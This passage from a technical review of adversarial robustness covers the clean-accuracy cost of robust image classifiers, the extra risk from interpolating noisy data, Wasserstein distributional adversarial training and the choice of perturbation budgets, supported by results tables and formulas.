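| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance ½ | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

The largest drop in clean accuracy is on CIFAR-100, where the classifier has to distinguish 100 classes. The smallest is under the Euclidean budget, which also allows the weakest attack. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of ½.

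Comparisons with the best ordinary networks give much larger gaps, up to 29 points on CIFAR-100, but these gaps also reflect differences in architecture. The matched comparison is also imperfect, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from different training recipes and about a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR under the per-pixel limit used additional data. Some of the measured gaps may be too small as a result.

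The mean clean accuracy of robust networks on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, the most recent year in the collection. At least part of the earlier loss of accuracy was therefore avoidable. Two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The first baseline used a similar architecture, and the second came from an older ImageNet training recipe.

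Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Robust Alignment* that standard adversarial training sacrifices some clean accuracy for little gain in robustness. They identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Using smaller perturbations for these images during training barely changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Using smaller perturbations for images farther from the decision boundary greatly reduced robustness.

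The training method combines weaker perturbations near the boundary with a term that encourages predictions to change smoothly between perturbed versions of an image. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255.

| Data and network | Clean, ordinary adversarial training | Clean, new method | AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training | AutoAttack, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
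| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.65% |

Both accuracies rise in all three cases, so ordinary adversarial training had not reached the best achievable trade-off between them, but the gains are below two percentage points. Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more than 9 points above the new method's.

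The amount of data also affects how much clean accuracy a robust model loses. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* cites Tsipras and colleagues' observation that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are very few training examples, as it did in the hedging experiments. It also cites Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that additional unlabeled data can reduce the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Neither effect would remove a trade-off like the one in the ten-feature example, which remains even when the learner knows the distribution exactly.

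### Fitting noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, including the noise. In regression this is called interpolation, and it can be harmless on clean data. An estimator can follow a good smooth curve almost everywhere and jump to the observed outcomes in tiny neighborhoods of the training inputs. New inputs rarely land in these neighborhoods, so the clean risk can still shrink at the minimax rate.

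An attacker can move inputs there deliberately. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* calculates how much this costs. Consider all estimators whose predictions at the $n$ training inputs are within $\delta$ of the observed outcomes, so that $\delta=0$ means an exact fit. For squared error and normally distributed noise, the minimax rate for these estimators is

$$r^{2(1\wedge\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\int\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

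The first two terms are the minimax rate without the interpolation requirement. The third is the extra error from fitting the noise, where $\xi_i$ is the noise in training example $i$ and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The maximum is over all training inputs within the attacker's reach and is zero if there are none.

The third term is easiest to understand when the true function is zero. An estimator with an exact fit must then output the noise $\xi_i$ at each training input $X_i$. The attacker moves the test input to the training input within reach that has the largest noise. This works against any exact fit, so a better network architecture can't prevent it.

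For an exact fit, the size of the third term depends on $nr^d$, which is roughly the number of training inputs the attacker can reach. When $nr^d$ is small, the term is of the same order. Once $nr^d$ is of order 1, the risk no longer goes to zero as the sample grows. If $nr^d$ grows faster than $\log n$, the risk increases without limit, like $\log(nr^d)$.

With one input feature and smoothness $\beta=1$, an estimator that smooths the noise can withstand far larger attacks before its rate deteriorates:

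| Training examples | Critical attack size without interpolation | Critical attack size with an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |

These values ignore constants. In the second column, the attack's effect on the true function becomes as large as the clean error. In the third, a test input only has to be close enough to a noisy training example.

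More training data can make an interpolating estimator less robust. With more examples, an attack of fixed size can reach more noisy outcomes, and the largest outcome within reach tends to increase. The paper calls this a "curse of sample size".

Stopping short of an exact fit avoids the problem if $\delta$ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The largest of 1,000 independent noise values is typically between three and four standard deviations, so an estimator allowed that much error hardly has to fit the noise. If $\delta$ grows more slowly, like $(\log n)^t$ with $t<\tfrac12$, the risk can't shrink at any polynomial rate once the attacker can typically reach a training input.

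Simulations show the same pattern. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions for the function $x^3-x$ on $[-2,2]$, with 80 training examples and a noise variance of 0.5.

| Estimator | No attack | Attack size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no required fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same estimator, changed at training inputs to fit within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same estimator, changed at training inputs to fit within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
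| Singular-kernel estimator, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer neural network with the smallest weights, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimators are equally accurate without an attack, but those required to fit the data more closely have larger errors under attack. For another function and an attack size of 0.1, increasing the training examples from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel estimator's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

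The paper also trained a neural network to predict fuel consumption from a car's weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the median clean error rose from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under an attack of size 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The final values vary greatly between random splits of the data, with standard errors of 0.253 for the clean error and 1.213 for the error under attack. The median error under attack was lowest after 20 passes and the median clean error after 30, which suggests stopping training earlier when attacks are likely.

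This theory applies less to image networks than the paper's discussion of deep learning suggests. With $n$ fixed, adding input features spreads the training examples further apart. For 1,000 examples, the attack size at which the risk stops converging is about 0.001 with one feature and 0.5 with ten. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nr^d$ is practically zero at the usual attack sizes. Interpolation could still matter if images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, but the theorem assumes that inputs fill the whole cube.

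### Training against distributional attacks

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each training image within its own limit. Training against a shared budget is harder because the best perturbation of one image depends on all the others. In 2018, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoided this difficulty by putting a fixed penalty on movement, as in the duality formula for shared budgets, which lets the attacker choose each perturbation separately and makes training practical.

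Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a fixed penalty may be right for some budget, but nothing guarantees that it is close to right for the budget one wants. The relation between penalty and budget also changes during training, because it depends on how steep the network's loss is.

Their own method sets the budget directly. It replaces the pointwise attack in TRADES with a $W_2$ attack, and uses the ReDLR loss described earlier to find perturbations and cross-entropy to update the network. ReDLR isn't used for the update because it is flat on misclassified images, so the network would learn nothing from them.

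Training works through small batches of images, whereas the budget applies to the whole training set. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate the overall gradient size $\Upsilon$ from a random 10% of the training images and give each batch $B$ the budget

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same average within the batch. A batch whose images have steeper gradients gets a larger budget. If the network stayed fixed and $\Upsilon$ were exact, the combined attack on all batches would respect the overall limit.

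They applied the method to five CIFAR-10 networks that earlier researchers had trained against pointwise attacks. They fine-tuned each network for at most 20 passes through 40,000 of the original training images, with an attack budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Network and earlier training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network (2019), CIFAR-10 only | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
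| 2024 network, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| 2020 network, additional real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| First 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Second 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Fine-tuning raises every network's accuracy under the $W_2$ attack, by 5.4 points on average, and lowers every network's clean accuracy, by 2.0 points on average. Pointwise robustness falls in the three of the five networks whose earlier training used additional images, although the abstract states that fine-tuning maintains it.

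The change of data may explain part of these losses. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower pointwise accuracy to fine-tuning on the original images alone. A control network given the same additional training, but against pointwise attacks, would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the distributional defense.

The gains under the $W_2$ attack also need testing with a stronger attack, because training and evaluation both used W-PGD, which can miss much of the possible damage. For a CIFAR-100 network with 73.85% clean accuracy, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* reports 24.59% accuracy under W-PGD alone but 14.70% under a version of WDA with the same $W_2$ budget and candidates from the minimum-margin attack. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning could therefore be resistance to W-PGD specifically.

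The results also depend heavily on the training settings. For the first 2023 network, updating all layers with a high learning rate cut clean accuracy to 57.68% and accuracy under the $W_2$ attack to 18.69%. Updating only the last layer gave the result in the table.

### Choosing a budget

For a pointwise attack, an upper limit on a sensible budget is the largest change that leaves the true label intact. Even below that limit, a larger budget isn't automatically safer. The one-feature regression problem shows what happens when the expected and the actual $W_2$ budget differ:

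| Budget used to choose the slope | Slope | Risk with no attack | Risk at budget 0.25 | Risk at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.87 |

Preparing for an attack twice as strong as the real one gives a risk of 1.59, slightly worse than no defense. The middle slope raises the risk on clean data only a little, and its risk is never far from the lowest at the budgets shown.

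Whether a defense is worthwhile depends on the probability of an attack as well as its size. Suppose an attack occurs with probability $q$, and otherwise the data are clean. In the example with the jump, the full midpoint rule adds 0.025 to the clean error and removes 0.05 from the adversarial error, so it beats no defense only if $q>\tfrac13$. The best compromise sets $c=q/(1+q)$, which is about 0.09 for a 10% probability of attack. In the ten-feature example, dropping the weak features beats no defense only if $q$ exceeds about 54%, while reducing their weight to 0.1 does so from about 31%.

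In the minimax theory, the estimator of Peng and Yang needs no wider bandwidth than on clean data when the attack is below a critical size, so it doesn't lose detail to extra smoothing. The critical size shrinks as the sample grows, so an attack size that needs no special defense with little data may need one with more.

The right Wasserstein radius also depends on what the ball represents. If the ball accounts for the error from a small sample, the aim is good performance on new clean data, so a learner can choose the radius by testing on examples held back from training. The radius should shrink as the sample grows. If the ball represents an attacker, held-back clean data are a poor guide, because they show how much the defense hurts clean performance but not how much it helps under attack. The learner then has to set the radius from an estimate of what the attacker can do.

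When the perturbation budget is uncertain, a model can be trained on several budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the budget at random during training from zero and $N$ positive levels. It uses zero, meaning clean images, with probability $M/(M+N)$ and each positive level with probability $1/(M+N)$. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two values of $M$.

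| Network | $M$ | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08% | 86.44% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77% | 87.01% | 80.58% | 66.83% | 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19% | 88.98% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56% | 88.49% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |

More clean images improved the smaller network's accuracy at every budget. They raised the larger network's clean accuracy by 0.37 points but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.64 points. The right proportion of clean images must therefore be found separately for each network.
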